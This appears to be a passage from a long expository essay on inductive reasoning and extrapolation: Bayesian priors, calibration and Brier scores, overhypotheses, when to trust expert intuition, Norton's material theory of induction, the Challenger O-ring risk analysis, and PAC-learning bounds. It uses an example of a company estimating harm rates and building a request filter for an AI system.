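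No such repair helps with bank transfers if the company has wrongly assumed that all requests have the same rate of harm. Suppose the true rate is one in 1,000 for requests like those in March and one in two for transfers. After 1,000 ordinary requests with one harmful answer, the posterior has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.14 percentage points. After 100,000 with 100 harmful answers, the standard deviation is only 0.01 points, but the company's estimate for transfers is still about 50 points too low. Checking the model against these data would not reveal the mistake, because the data fit the model.

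### Calibration and scoring

A posterior can be narrow and wrong, so we need to compare stated probabilities with outcomes. Bayes' rule guarantees calibration only if rates of harm vary across systems as the prior describes and the rest of the model is correct. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) explains that the guarantee can fail if the prior differs from the frequencies in the world, and that some false hypotheses will then often receive high probability.

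Calibration alone is a modest achievement. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but of no help to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. A scoring rule also takes account of how informative the forecasts are. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, written as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the average score is

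p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If p is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 90% scores 0.25. The score is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest probability gives the best expected result. The first term, 0.21 for both forecasters, is the uncertainty that remains at that level of information. The second term is the error in measuring that uncertainty, which adds 0.04 to the second forecaster's score. The forecaster who always says 30% has no such error but still scores 0.21, while one who knew each day's weather in advance would score 0.

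Both terms affect the scores reported by Ergun and colleagues. They first predicted a test's outcomes from success rates in millions of published results from other tests, then added up to 31 outcomes from the test itself. Without any of those outcomes, their average Brier score was 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. With 31 outcomes, it was 0.174, and the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies had fallen from 0.24 to 0.06. The published results from other tests had not helped on average, so almost all the improvement came from the test's own outcomes.

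In that experiment, a random split decided which items of a test the program could learn from and which items scored it, so the two halves were alike. This check doesn't apply when the forecast cases are unlike the scored ones. Someone who gives each answer a 99.9% chance of being harmless is very well calibrated on the March requests, with an average Brier score of 0.001. If half of all transfers go wrong, the same forecast scores 0.5 on transfers, twice as bad as a forecast of 50%. We can compute that score only once we have outcomes for transfers. Until then, trusting the forecaster's record means making an induction from one kind of case to another. Numerical estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe face the same difficulty.

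Imprecise probabilities lack even part of this check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that no single-number scoring rule can be strictly proper for them. Someone who gives every event a probability "between 0 and 1" is never wrong, and it is unclear how much to penalise them for being so imprecise.

### Measuring and reducing

The measuring view, that probabilities only express uncertainty, is right about untested bank transfers, since faultless answers to other requests need not change anyone's opinion of how transfers will be handled. It is also right that the formulas of probability contain no information about the world. But probabilities depend on a model, so they are not measurements in the way a thermometer reading is, and nobody can tell whether they are accurate without outcomes to compare them with.

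The view that probabilistic reasoning reduces uncertainty is more plausible for the next ordinary answer. After 1,000 clean tests, Laplace's rule raises the probability that that answer is harmless from 50% to 99.9%. Someone who looked at the same tests without calculating might well have settled on 90% or 100%. The test results reduce the uncertainty, and the calculation determines by how much, if the model is right. This is useful because people often infer too much or too little from what they see.

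Probability theory itself seems closer to measuring uncertainty than to reducing it, but people can reduce uncertainty by combining the theory with relevant evidence. The theory can help even before the company tests its first transfer. The calculation behind Good's theorem also gives the value of an observation that isn't free, which helps the company decide how many transfers are worth testing.

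## Prior knowledge and intuition when observations are few

Suppose the company connects a few bank accounts and has the system make five test transfers, all of which go through correctly. Two employees want to estimate how often transfers will fail. Anna knows nothing about payments and treats every failure rate as equally likely, as Laplace did. Ben has worked on payment software for years and expected a failure rate of about 1% before the tests.

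We can again write both opinions as Beta distributions, this time for the failure rate, so each failure adds one to the first number and each clean test adds one to the second. Anna starts with Beta(1,1) and Ben with Beta(1,99), and each person's estimate is the mean of their distribution.

| Clean tests so far | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.95% |
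| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.09% |

Anna's estimate is still fifteen times Ben's after five tests, but only about a tenth higher after 1,000. Statisticians describe this as the data washing out the prior.

Ben starts with the opinion that Anna would reach after 98 clean tests. Five real tests would change that opinion little, but 1,000 would change it a lot. His starting opinion is reasonable if he has watched very similar systems complete about a hundred transfers. If he chose 1% because it sounded about right, nearly all his confidence after five tests comes from that guess.

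Data reduce a prior's influence only if the rival hypotheses predict those data differently. Suppose all the test transfers were small, and the employees disagree about whether the system mishandles half of all transfers above $10,000 or none of them. Anna gives the hypothesis that it mishandles half a 30% chance, and Ben gives it 1%. The likelihood ratio is 1, as with the March requests, so after a million small transfers Anna still says 30% and Ben still says 1%. Five correctly handled transfers above $10,000 would bring Anna down to about 1.3%, because the probability of that result is 1/32 if half of such transfers fail.

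### Generalising from one case

In 1843 Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases thousands of instances without an exception give it little support. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, answered that it depends largely on how uniform we believe a kind of thing to be in the respect that interests us. They then tested whether ordinary people reason this way.

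They asked 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. The explorer finds a rare element called floridium, a bird called the shreeble and members of a tribe called the Barratos. Depending on the version of the questionnaire, the explorer sees one, three or 20 examples, all with a given property. The students estimated what percentage of all such cases on the island had the property, and explained why. The averages below cover all three sample sizes.

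| Property | Students who said the kind is uniform | Students who said it varies | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 8 | 94% |
| Floridium burns with a green flame | 31 | 6 | 94% |
| Barratos men are brown | 31 | 8 | 94% |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 8 | 19 | 84% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 22 | 81% |
| Barratos men are obese | 5 | 31 | 58% |

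For the top three properties, the most common estimate was 100%, even after a single example. On average, students generalised further from one example of these than from 20 examples of the bottom three. Sample size had a clear effect only on the estimates for obesity. It seemed to matter a little for the colour of shreebles, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

The students gave their reasons after their estimates, so some of the reasons may be rationalisations. Because nobody has ever seen a shreeble, the study can show that people's estimates fit their beliefs about uniformity, but not that those beliefs are right. On John Norton's account, facts about elements justify the inference from one piece of metal, so merely believing in such facts is not enough.

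Sometimes people think a group is uniform because they know little about it. In 1980 George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers videos of a man making a choice, for example between classical and rock music. The students generalised more from his choice if they thought he attended the other university. Nisbett and colleagues repeated the experiment with videos said to come from Michigan or Ohio State. They found a difference of about the same size, but their sample was smaller and the difference could have been due to chance. Some of their students first listed the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in question. These students generalised more, especially about their own university, although they had learned nothing new about it.

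Sapir (2025), in *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples*, argues that machine learning rests on a broad, unstated assumption of uniformity, namely that cases with similar features usually have similar outcomes.

### Learning how uniform a kind is

We can also learn from experience how uniform a kind is. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) explain how in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, starting with an example from Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each contains only black marbles or only white ones. If the first marble from a new bag is black, they will expect the rest to be black too. Goodman called a generalisation like "each bag in this stack has a single colour" an overhypothesis.

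Suppose there are only two overhypotheses. Either every bag has a single colour, with black and white bags equally common, or every bag is an even mixture of black and white. We start by giving single-coloured bags a 10% chance, then draw two marbles from each of several large bags. Two marbles from a single-coloured bag always match, while two from a mixed bag match half the time, so each matching pair doubles the odds in favour of single-coloured bags. Five matching pairs raise the odds from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78%, and ten raise the probability to 99%.

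Now we draw one black marble from a new bag. The probability that the next marble from that bag is also black is 55% without the earlier pairs, 89% after five matching pairs, and 99.6% after ten. The evidence from the new bag is the same each time, but how much we can infer from it depends on what we saw in the other bags.

This works only if we draw at least twice from some of the bags. Drawing one marble from each of 20 bags would leave the answer at 55%, because both overhypotheses give each marble an equal chance of being black or white. The same happens in Kemp and colleagues' model. Drawing one marble from each of 64 bags does not change the model's probabilities for how uniform the bags are, while drawing two from each of 32 bags gives more information about uniformity than any other way of dividing the 64 draws.

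Their model has a hierarchical prior, which means that the prior has adjustable numbers of its own and the model learns these from data. The number α is small if each bag tends towards a single colour and large if every bag resembles the stack as a whole. The number β is the share of black marbles in the whole stack. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is

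(1 + αβ)/(1 + α)

This is Carnap's formula for a single observation, with α in place of λ and β in place of 1/k, except that the model estimates these numbers from the other bags.

To imitate the island study, Kemp and colleagues replaced the bags with 20 imaginary tribes and gave the model 20 members of each. Everyone in a tribe had the same skin colour, while the rate of obesity ranged from 10% to 40%. They then gave the model one brown, obese member of a new tribe. It predicted that about 99% of the tribe was brown, but it needed many more obese members to predict that most of the tribe was obese. Another version, which could not learn how uniform tribes are, predicted 75% for both properties. The first version's predictions matched the students' answers, which shows that experience of this kind would be enough to produce those answers. The researchers made up the 20 tribes, so the match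 doesn't show that the students had such experience.

An experiment with small children gives more direct evidence that people learn overhypotheses. Linda Smith and colleagues (2002) taught 17-month-olds the names of four invented kinds of object over eight weeks, using two examples of each kind that had the same shape but different colours, textures and sizes. When the children saw an object of a new kind and had to pick another of the same kind from three candidates, they chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time. Children of that age don't normally do this. Children who had the same training without the names did not extend the lesson to new kinds, although the model predicts that they should have, as long as they understood which objects belonged together.

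Hierarchical priors still require assumptions. Kemp and colleagues had to specify a prior for α, and they suggest that in people the highest level of such knowledge may be innate. Someone also has to decide that the new bag belongs to the stack. If the company had records of 50 earlier payment programs, it could use them to estimate how well a program's first five transfers predict the rest, but it would still have to judge whether an AI system is similar enough to those programs for the records to apply.

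### Predictions from a single number

People may know more about a kind than how uniform it is. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film would earn in total if it had earned $10 million so far, or how long a man would live if he was now 18. Each student got only one number per topic and had to guess without complicated calculations.

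The researchers compared the answers with Bayesian predictions. For most topics they took the prior from public records, such as the earnings of 5,302 films. They assumed that we are equally likely to come across a film at any point on the way to its total earnings, so if the total is T, every amount below T has likelihood 1/T. The prediction is the median of the posterior, so the true total is equally likely to be above or below it.

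The best prediction depends on the shape of the prior. Life spans form a bell curve around 75 years, so about 75 is a sensible prediction for a man of 18, 39 or 51, and someone aged 96 probably won't live much longer. Film earnings are distributed differently, with most films earning little and a few earning enormous amounts. The prior probability that a film earns a total of T is roughly proportional to T^(−γ), where γ is a constant. Multiplying this by the likelihood 1/T gives a posterior in which the chance that the total exceeds x is (t/x)^γ, where t is the amount earned so far. The median of this posterior is 2^(1/γ) times t. For real films the multiplier is about 1.5, so we should predict $9 million for a film that has earned $6 million and $60 million for one that has earned $40 million. The same rule would be wrong for life spans, because it would predict that a ten-year-old will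 die at 15 and a 75-year-old at 112.

The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictions for life spans, film earnings, film lengths, poem lengths and the terms of US representatives, and close to them for cake baking times. With a standard "uninformative" prior, which treats all topics alike, one would double every number and expect an 83-year-old to live to 166.

The students' answers for the reigns of pharaohs were too high. Based on the records, one should add about six and a half years to however long a pharaoh has already ruled. The students also added a constant, but it was roughly twice as large. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical reign was, the median answer was 30 years, compared with about 16 based on the records. The students apparently used the right kind of rule with the wrong number. They also disagreed with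 each other more about pharaohs than about anything else, which suggests that widely varying guesses may be a sign of poor priors.

This may not mean that each student made an optimal inference, because the results are medians over many students, and no student answered more than one question per topic. Suppose each student thought of one person who had died at a greater age than the man in the question, and gave that person's age at death. If those people were a fair sample, the median answer would be within about four years of the Bayesian prediction, even though no student had combined a prior with a likelihood. For another topic, time spent on hold on the telephone, the researchers had no agreed distribution and chose the prior that best fitted the answers, so a good fit there is weak evidence. For the five topics with the closest match, however, they took the priors from records and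 adjusted nothing to fit the students' answers. That is good evidence that students as a group know a lot about these quantities, but much weaker evidence about how any one of them reasons.

### When to trust an intuition

Intuition can also ignore the prior completely. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at age four. When asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of one as exceptional as her early reading. But early reading predicts later grades only weakly. If Julie's reading was two standard deviations above average and its correlation with grades was 0.3, the best guess would be a grade average only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean.

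Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition for much of his career, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts who make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions under which experts develop trustworthy intuitions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict the outcome, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise depends on conditions like these.

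Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could recognise dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Traders who pick individual stocks do not meet the first condition, because any public information that predicted a stock's price would already have changed the price.

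Long-term political forecasting probably fails the same test. Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, which is a good reason not to rely on their intuitions. Kahneman and Klein go a little too far in concluding that the task is impossible, since the failure of these experts does not show that nobody could do better.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In the early twentieth century, one doctor often felt that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by touching the patient's tongue. He was usually right, because he did not wash his hands and was spreading the disease.

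We can't judge from confidence whether an intuition meets the two conditions. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he kept feeling sure. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often reflects how well the available information fits together, even if that information is poor.

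Even experts may not notice when they have left the area in which they practised. A firefighter's sense of when a building will collapse comes from ordinary fires, and may fail in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has unexpected damage. A reviewer who has judged thousands of answers, with prompt feedback on mistakes, may be very good at spotting harmful ones, but may feel just as sure about bank transfers without having judged any.

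### Whether to put a number on it

People often have a feeling about a risk but no method for turning it into a probability. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky advised against making up a number in such cases, calculating with it and adopting the result as one's final belief. He thinks the laws of probability are binding but that people often cannot do the calculations those laws require. Our evolved ability to deal with uncertainty may then serve us better than arithmetic with invented numbers.

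Yudkowsky's example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the world. He worried about it less than he would have about a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. But he also admitted that he could not make a million statements as well supported as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. The first judgment implies a risk below one in a million, and the second implies a risk above it. Calculating with either figure would give a precise-looking answer that depended on how the question was asked. Calculation can also make errors larger. If three made-up probabilities are each three times too high, their product is 27 times too high.

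Certain theorems show that consistent decisions are equivalent to maximising expected value. Some people take this as a reason to write down numerical probabilities, but *The Bayesian Mindset* points out that the theorems only require people to act as if they had probabilities.

The best reason for writing down numerical estimates is that it lets other people check them. If Ben says only that transfers are "probably fine", he can claim to have been right whether five or fifty in a thousand fail. If he says 1%, the company can compare his estimate with the results, and after many forecasts it can compute his Brier score. Writing numbers down also gives Ben the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill. It can also help people notice contradictions in their views, as it did for Yudkowsky, who might have missed the conflict in his views on the collider if he had only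 called the risk "tiny".

We can follow Yudkowsky's advice and still write numbers down, since he objected to adopting the result of the calculation as a final belief. When a calculation and a strong intuition disagree, the two conditions for expertise help us judge which to doubt first. For a forecast about the next version of the system, feedback may come too rarely to train anyone's intuition. A stated number is useful even then, because other people can question it. For example, Anna can point out that Ben's prior is equivalent to 98 more clean transfers than hers, and ask what evidence he has for the difference.

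## Background facts that justify an extrapolation

Anna could also ask Ben why his experience with payment software should tell them anything about an AI system. The most useful answer would be a fact, for example that both kinds of system send every transfer through the same checking program at the bank. The philosopher John Norton argues that induction has no universal rules, and that every good inductive inference depends instead on some fact of this kind.

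### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003) compares two arguments in *A Material Theory of Induction*. The first is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The arguments have the same form, but chemists accept the first after measuring a few samples, while the second is weak. This is because samples of one element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. There are exceptions among the elements, such as sulfur, which exists in several forms with different melting points. The conclusion about bismuth could therefore be false even though it is true that samples of an element generally share their properties.

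Norton argues that limiting the rule to generalisations about uniform kinds would not repair it. If the rule may not mention particular facts about bismuth or wax, "uniform" can only mean that generalising about the kind works.

A good generalisation extends only some of a sample's properties to unobserved cases. Marie Curie isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride and, from this one sample, announced what its crystals look like in general. Norton (2014) points out in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* that the rule "some are, so all are" would also have let her conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris, because her sample was there. She generalised the shape of the crystals because earlier chemists had found that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form.

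*The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (Norton, 2024) also gives a general argument for the theory. An inductive conclusion goes beyond its premises, so for any inductive rule we can describe circumstances in which it regularly fails. Whether we are in such circumstances is a question of fact. For example, past snowy winters are a good reason to expect more of them where the climate is stable, but a poor one where it is warming. No single fact seems able to justify inductions about every subject. Mill proposed that nature is uniform, but any version of this claim precise enough to use has many exceptions.

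The theory is useful even to people who doubt that it fully explains induction. Nobody can say how reliable "some are, so all are" is in general, but a chemist can investigate whether bismuth has more than one form. The inference can still be wrong, but the risk depends on a statement that people can test.

### Probability needs facts too

Norton holds that the probability calculus, like any other inductive method, works only where the facts suit it. Norton's *Why Not Bayes* argues that a logic of induction must treat some logically possible events as unlikely, because otherwise it would support no predictions. Whether those events really are rare is contingent, so each such logic suits some possible situations and not others.

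Laplace applied his rule of succession to 5,000 years of sunrises and put the odds of another at 1,826,214 to 1. The rule treats sunrises as independent events with the same unknown probability. But they all result from the rotation of the same planet, so a cosmic catastrophe that stopped one would stop the later ones too. Laplace added that the odds are far higher for anyone who knows what causes the days.

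Norton also applies the rule to waking up in the morning. It gives a 20-year-old about a one in 7,300 chance of not waking tomorrow and a 100-year-old about one in 36,500, because the older person has woken up more times. American mortality tables imply about one in 311,000 for a man of 20 and one in 1,000 for a woman of 100. The rule would be correct for a coin drawn at random from an urn in which every bias is equally common. The contents of the urn would justify giving every bias equal weight, as Laplace does, and the way coins land would justify treating the tosses as independent.

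Sometimes the facts do not allow ordinary probabilities at all. According to the steady-state theory, a rejected account of the universe, hydrogen atoms appear at random throughout an infinite space, with no region favoured. If each cubic mile has the same positive probability of containing the next atom, the probabilities add up to infinity, and if each has probability zero, they add up to zero. The total should be 1. (One can escape by giving up the axiom that allows us to add infinitely many probabilities.)

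Many Bayesians would answer that the probability calculus only keeps a person's opinions consistent, as Howson says, and was never meant to contain facts about the world. Proofs show that anyone whose opinions violate the calculus can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Norton replies that these proofs assume, among other things, that people will take either side of a bet at their own stated odds. Someone who is never willing to do that can avoid guaranteed losses without obeying all the axioms.

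Norton is right that the probability calculus needs assumptions about the world, such as a prior, but that doesn't mean we should often do without probabilities. The sunrise and mortality table examples need a better probability model, and the cases that no such model can handle tend to be exotic. Norton's own position is close to this. In the preface to *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he calls probabilistic methods "wonders" where they apply, and asks only that people show in each case that the methods do apply.

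### What supports the supporting facts

Chemists learned by induction that elements are uniform. According to Norton's theory, that induction also needed a supporting fact, and if that fact was learned by induction, it needed another, and so on in a regress.

In 2003, Norton answered that the regress is harmless. Someone defending a general rule of induction must justify it by a second rule and the second by a third, and soon runs out of rules. But the claim about bismuth can be justified by the atomic structure of elements, then by the experiments that revealed it, and so on through ordinary science. Norton left open where this chain would end, and suggested it might be in "brute facts of experience".

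Norton (2009), in *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction*, reports an objection by the philosopher Thomas Kelly that, on Norton's theory, induction could never have begun. Kelly argues that just before people first learned something by induction, they knew only particular observations and whatever follows from these deductively, and that none of this is general enough to justify a first inductive inference.

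Norton replies that Kelly imagines knowledge as a tower, in which each stone rests only on lower ones. He compares science instead to an arch, in which the stones hold one another up once the last is in place and the builders have removed the scaffolding. The scaffolding corresponds to hypotheses, general statements that scientists can adopt provisionally, draw inferences with the help of, and look for evidence for afterwards. If they find none, they must withdraw both the hypothesis and the inferences that depended on it.

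Newton's theory of gravity is one of his examples. Many curves pass through the observed positions of Venus, and astronomers choose an ellipse because it follows from the law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. But Newton also used the orbits as evidence for the law. He showed that if gravity weakened at a different rate, the long axis of each planet's orbit would slowly turn, and observed that these axes stay almost fixed.

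Norton accepts that there are circles in this reasoning, but holds that a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined. Circular arguments for general rules of induction leave it undetermined, since counterinduction, the rule of expecting past patterns to fail, can be defended in the same way. In science, many separate observations determine the answer. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz went through falling weights, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries, and found in each that when one form of the capacity for work disappears, another replaces it. A working perpetual motion machine would therefore conflict with much of physics at once.

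But all these observations are of the past, so Hume's question also applies to the network as a whole. A second network could contain the same observations, but with laws that all hold until 2050 and then change. Its parts would support each other as well as the parts of ours do. Norton expects further evidence to eliminate all but one of any set of rival networks. Here that evidence would not arrive until 2050, and people have to make plans before then.

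The network does help with the smaller question of whether to expect an exception in one place while the rest of science stays the same. Someone who predicts that bismuth will melt at a different temperature next year, although atoms will behave as before, has to explain away a great deal of chemistry and physics. Most extrapolations that people worry about in practice are local in this way.

Suppose bismuth is an element but all the available evidence suggests that it is a mixture. Ruth Weintraub's objection to Norton's theory is that a person with this evidence would not be justified in believing that all bismuth melts at 271°C. Norton agrees, but says that his theory is about which statements support which others, not about anyone's beliefs. Someone deciding whether to trust an extrapolation therefore needs evidence that the supporting fact is true.

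### Predicting with almost no background knowledge

The physicist and philosopher Richard Dawid objected that some inductions seem reasonable even though we know no fact that could support them. He used a thought experiment that Norton had invented for another purpose, in which a tiny mass sits exactly on top of a perfectly smooth dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the mass to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment and in any direction, but they assign these outcomes no probabilities. Suppose people repeat the experiment 20,000 times and the mass slides off after 16.8 seconds every time. Most of us would expect 16.8 seconds on the next trial, but nothing in the physics supports this.

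Norton responds that if the results make us doubt the physics, whatever new theory we adopt can support the prediction. If we remain certain that the physics is complete, he says, we should make no prediction, just as a gambler who is certain that a roulette wheel is fair should ignore a long run of black. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, rejects the comparison because the gambler knows the probability of black and that earlier spins don't affect it, while the physics of the dome includes no such information.

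Peden defends Norton's theory differently, by finding a supporting fact in the size of the sample. In any finite series of more than 20,000 trials, over 99% of the possible selections of 20,000 trials have a share of 16.8-second waits within one percentage point of the share in the whole series, whatever that share is. Unless we have a reason to think our selection is unusual, we can infer that it is probably typical, and so that nearly all the trials in the series have a 16.8-second wait.

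The counting is correct, but most of those selections are scattered over the whole series, while the observed trials all came first. The same counting also supports contradictory predictions. Define a "dome-grue" trial as one that is among the first 20,000 and has a 16.8-second wait, or comes later and has a five-second wait. All the observed trials were dome-grue, so by the same argument the next one probably is too, which means a wait of five seconds. Peden acknowledges that the argument assumes we already know which properties are suitable for induction. He considers this fair because Dawid's challenge concerns one prediction, not induction as a whole. But a fact available for every large sample from a finite population is not very local, and the argument depends mostly on the additional knowledge of which properties are suitable.

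### The extrapolator's circle

Extrapolating from one population to another raises a related problem. Toxicologists feed chemicals to rats to learn what the chemicals do to people. In *Brute Science* (1996), the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argued that this works only if rats and people are alike in the respects that matter causally, and that evolution gives us reason to expect differences. To find out whether they are alike in those respects, we would apparently have to learn how the chemical acts in people, and then we would no longer need the rats.

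Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) and proposed a way out. Researchers first work out, step by step, how the chemical causes harm in the animal. They then compare animals and people only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that affect the outcome. They can also skip an early stage if any difference there would show up at a later stage they check.

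One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds that grow on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant, so we need to know which species is the better guide to people. In all three species, liver enzymes turn the poison into a compound that can damage DNA. Other enzymes then make this compound harmless, and mouse enzymes do this much better. Human livers are more like rat livers than mouse livers in this second step, so the rat is the better guide. Researchers can learn this from liver tissue samples, without giving people aflatoxin.

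This avoids the circle because the fact that researchers check, how an enzyme behaves, is not the fact they want to predict, how often people develop cancer. They still need to know where differences are likely, which they learn from experience with other chemicals and other species. That knowledge can be wrong. If people have an additional way of processing the poison that nobody has noticed, nobody will think to compare it. The method also says more about whether a chemical is likely to be harmful than about how many people a given dose would harm. (Computer scientists have since stated formal causal conditions under which a result carries over from one population to another.)

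### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger at a temperature of 31°F. Hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A pair of rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint. Engineers had examined the boosters from 23 earlier flights, all launched at between 53 and 81°F. On seven of these flights, hot gas had damaged or leaked past at least one of the six main rings in joints of this type.

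The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F, but managers overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the managers for comparing only the flights with damage. Those took place at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which suggests no clear pattern. A pattern appears when the 16 flights without damage are included, because all of them took place at 66°F or above. Damage had occurred on all four of the coldest flights, but on only three of the other 19.

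Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the data from all 23 flights in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989) to estimate the risk at 31°F. One of their models is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that a given main ring suffers damage and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the curve that fits the data best is

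ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 t

It gives the following estimates:

| Temperature | Chance of damage to each main ring | Expected number damaged out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 65°F | 8% | 0.5 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

Damage to a main ring did not usually lead to disaster, because the second ring could still hold the gas back. So Dalal and colleagues also estimated the chances of the later steps, from a leak past the main ring to the failure of the second. They concluded that the probability of a catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

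The 82% figure is very uncertain even if the logistic curve has the right shape, since the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 99%. Michael Lavine raised a more basic objection in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (1991). The data cannot determine which curve to use at 31°F, because curves that fit about equally well between 53 and 81°F can differ greatly below that range.

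The curve that Dalal and colleagues fitted could be made flat below 53°F, so that the chance of damage stays at 26% however cold it gets. This new curve would fit the 23 flights exactly as well as the original, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. A third curve could match both down to 53°F and then fall to zero. As with the bank transfers, more data from the range already tested would not help us choose among the three.

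Norton says that people who choose a curve because it is simple are really relying on facts about the process, such as that populations tend to grow exponentially. Here the relevant facts were about the rubber ring that sealed the booster joint. When a booster ignited, the pressure inside pushed the metal parts of the joint slightly apart in about 0.6 seconds, and the ring had to expand quickly to keep the gap closed. In 1985 Thiokol's engineers squeezed a ring between two metal plates and moved the plates apart by about as much as the joint would open. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

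Applying these tests to a rocket is also an extrapolation, because they used a pair of plates. But they match Steel's advice, because the recovery of the rubber was the stage most likely to differ between a launch at 31°F and one at 53°F, and the engineers could study it without a launch.

The tests are strong evidence against the curve that falls to zero, since a ring that recovers more slowly should not seal better. They don't establish 82%, and they don't even rule out the flat curve. A ring that needs more than ten minutes to recover at 50°F is already far too slow to close the gap by springing back. Yet the shuttles launched at 53, 57 and 58°F survived, so something else must have helped to seal their joints. It may have been the gas itself, whose pressure was supposed to push the ring into the gap. To know how well that would work at 31°F, the engineers would have had to test it too.

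The recommendation to wait for 53°F assumed only that cold would not make the rings safer, which the tests on rubber supported. It did not depend on whether the flat curve or the rising one was correct. A decision to launch needed evidence that the joints would still seal when it was 22 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier flight, and neither the flights nor the tests provided any.

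## Conditions under which learning transfers to a new distribution

Before the Challenger launch, engineers needed to know whether joints that had held at 53°F would also hold at 31°F. Learning theorists study a general version of this question: how must old and new cases be alike for a rule that works on the old ones to work on the new ones? They also prove how well the rule will work when the cases are alike in those ways. The no-free-lunch theorems show that some such condition is necessary.

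Suppose the company wants a filter that flags dangerous requests before the AI system answers them. Reviewers label a random sample of March requests as dangerous or safe. A program then searches a list of a million candidate rules for one that agrees with every label.

### When the distribution stays the same

In the 1980s, Leslie Valiant and then Anselm Blumer and colleagues worked out how many examples such a program needs. The argument is short if one of the candidates is exactly right. A rule is bad if it mislabels more than 1% of March requests. The chance that a bad rule matches the reviewers' label on one random request is below 0.99, so the chance that it matches on 1,700 of them is below 0.99^1,700, or about one in 26 million. With a million candidates, the chance that any bad rule matches all 1,700 labels is below 4%. The company can therefore be at least 96% sure, before it draws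 the sample, that the filter will mislabel no more than 1% of March requests.

In general, (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, where N is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error the company will tolerate and δ is the chance of failure it accepts. Blumer and colleagues extended this to infinite sets of rules by replacing ln N with the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "flag every request longer than x words" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label any single request either way but can't flag the shorter of two requests without also flagging the longer one.

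The guarantee holds only for new requests from the March distribution.

### Overlap and reweighting

Suppose medical requests grow from 2% of the traffic to 40%, while the mix within medical requests and within all other requests stays the same. The filter's error can then grow at most twentyfold, like the rate of harmful answers in the earlier example. If the filter mislabels 10% of medical requests and 0.1% of the others, its error rises from about 0.3% in March to 4.1% on the new traffic, which is below the bound of 20 times 0.3%, or 6%.

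To be sure of an error below 1% on the new traffic, the company needs an error below 0.05% on the March traffic. That takes 20 times as many labels, about 34,000.

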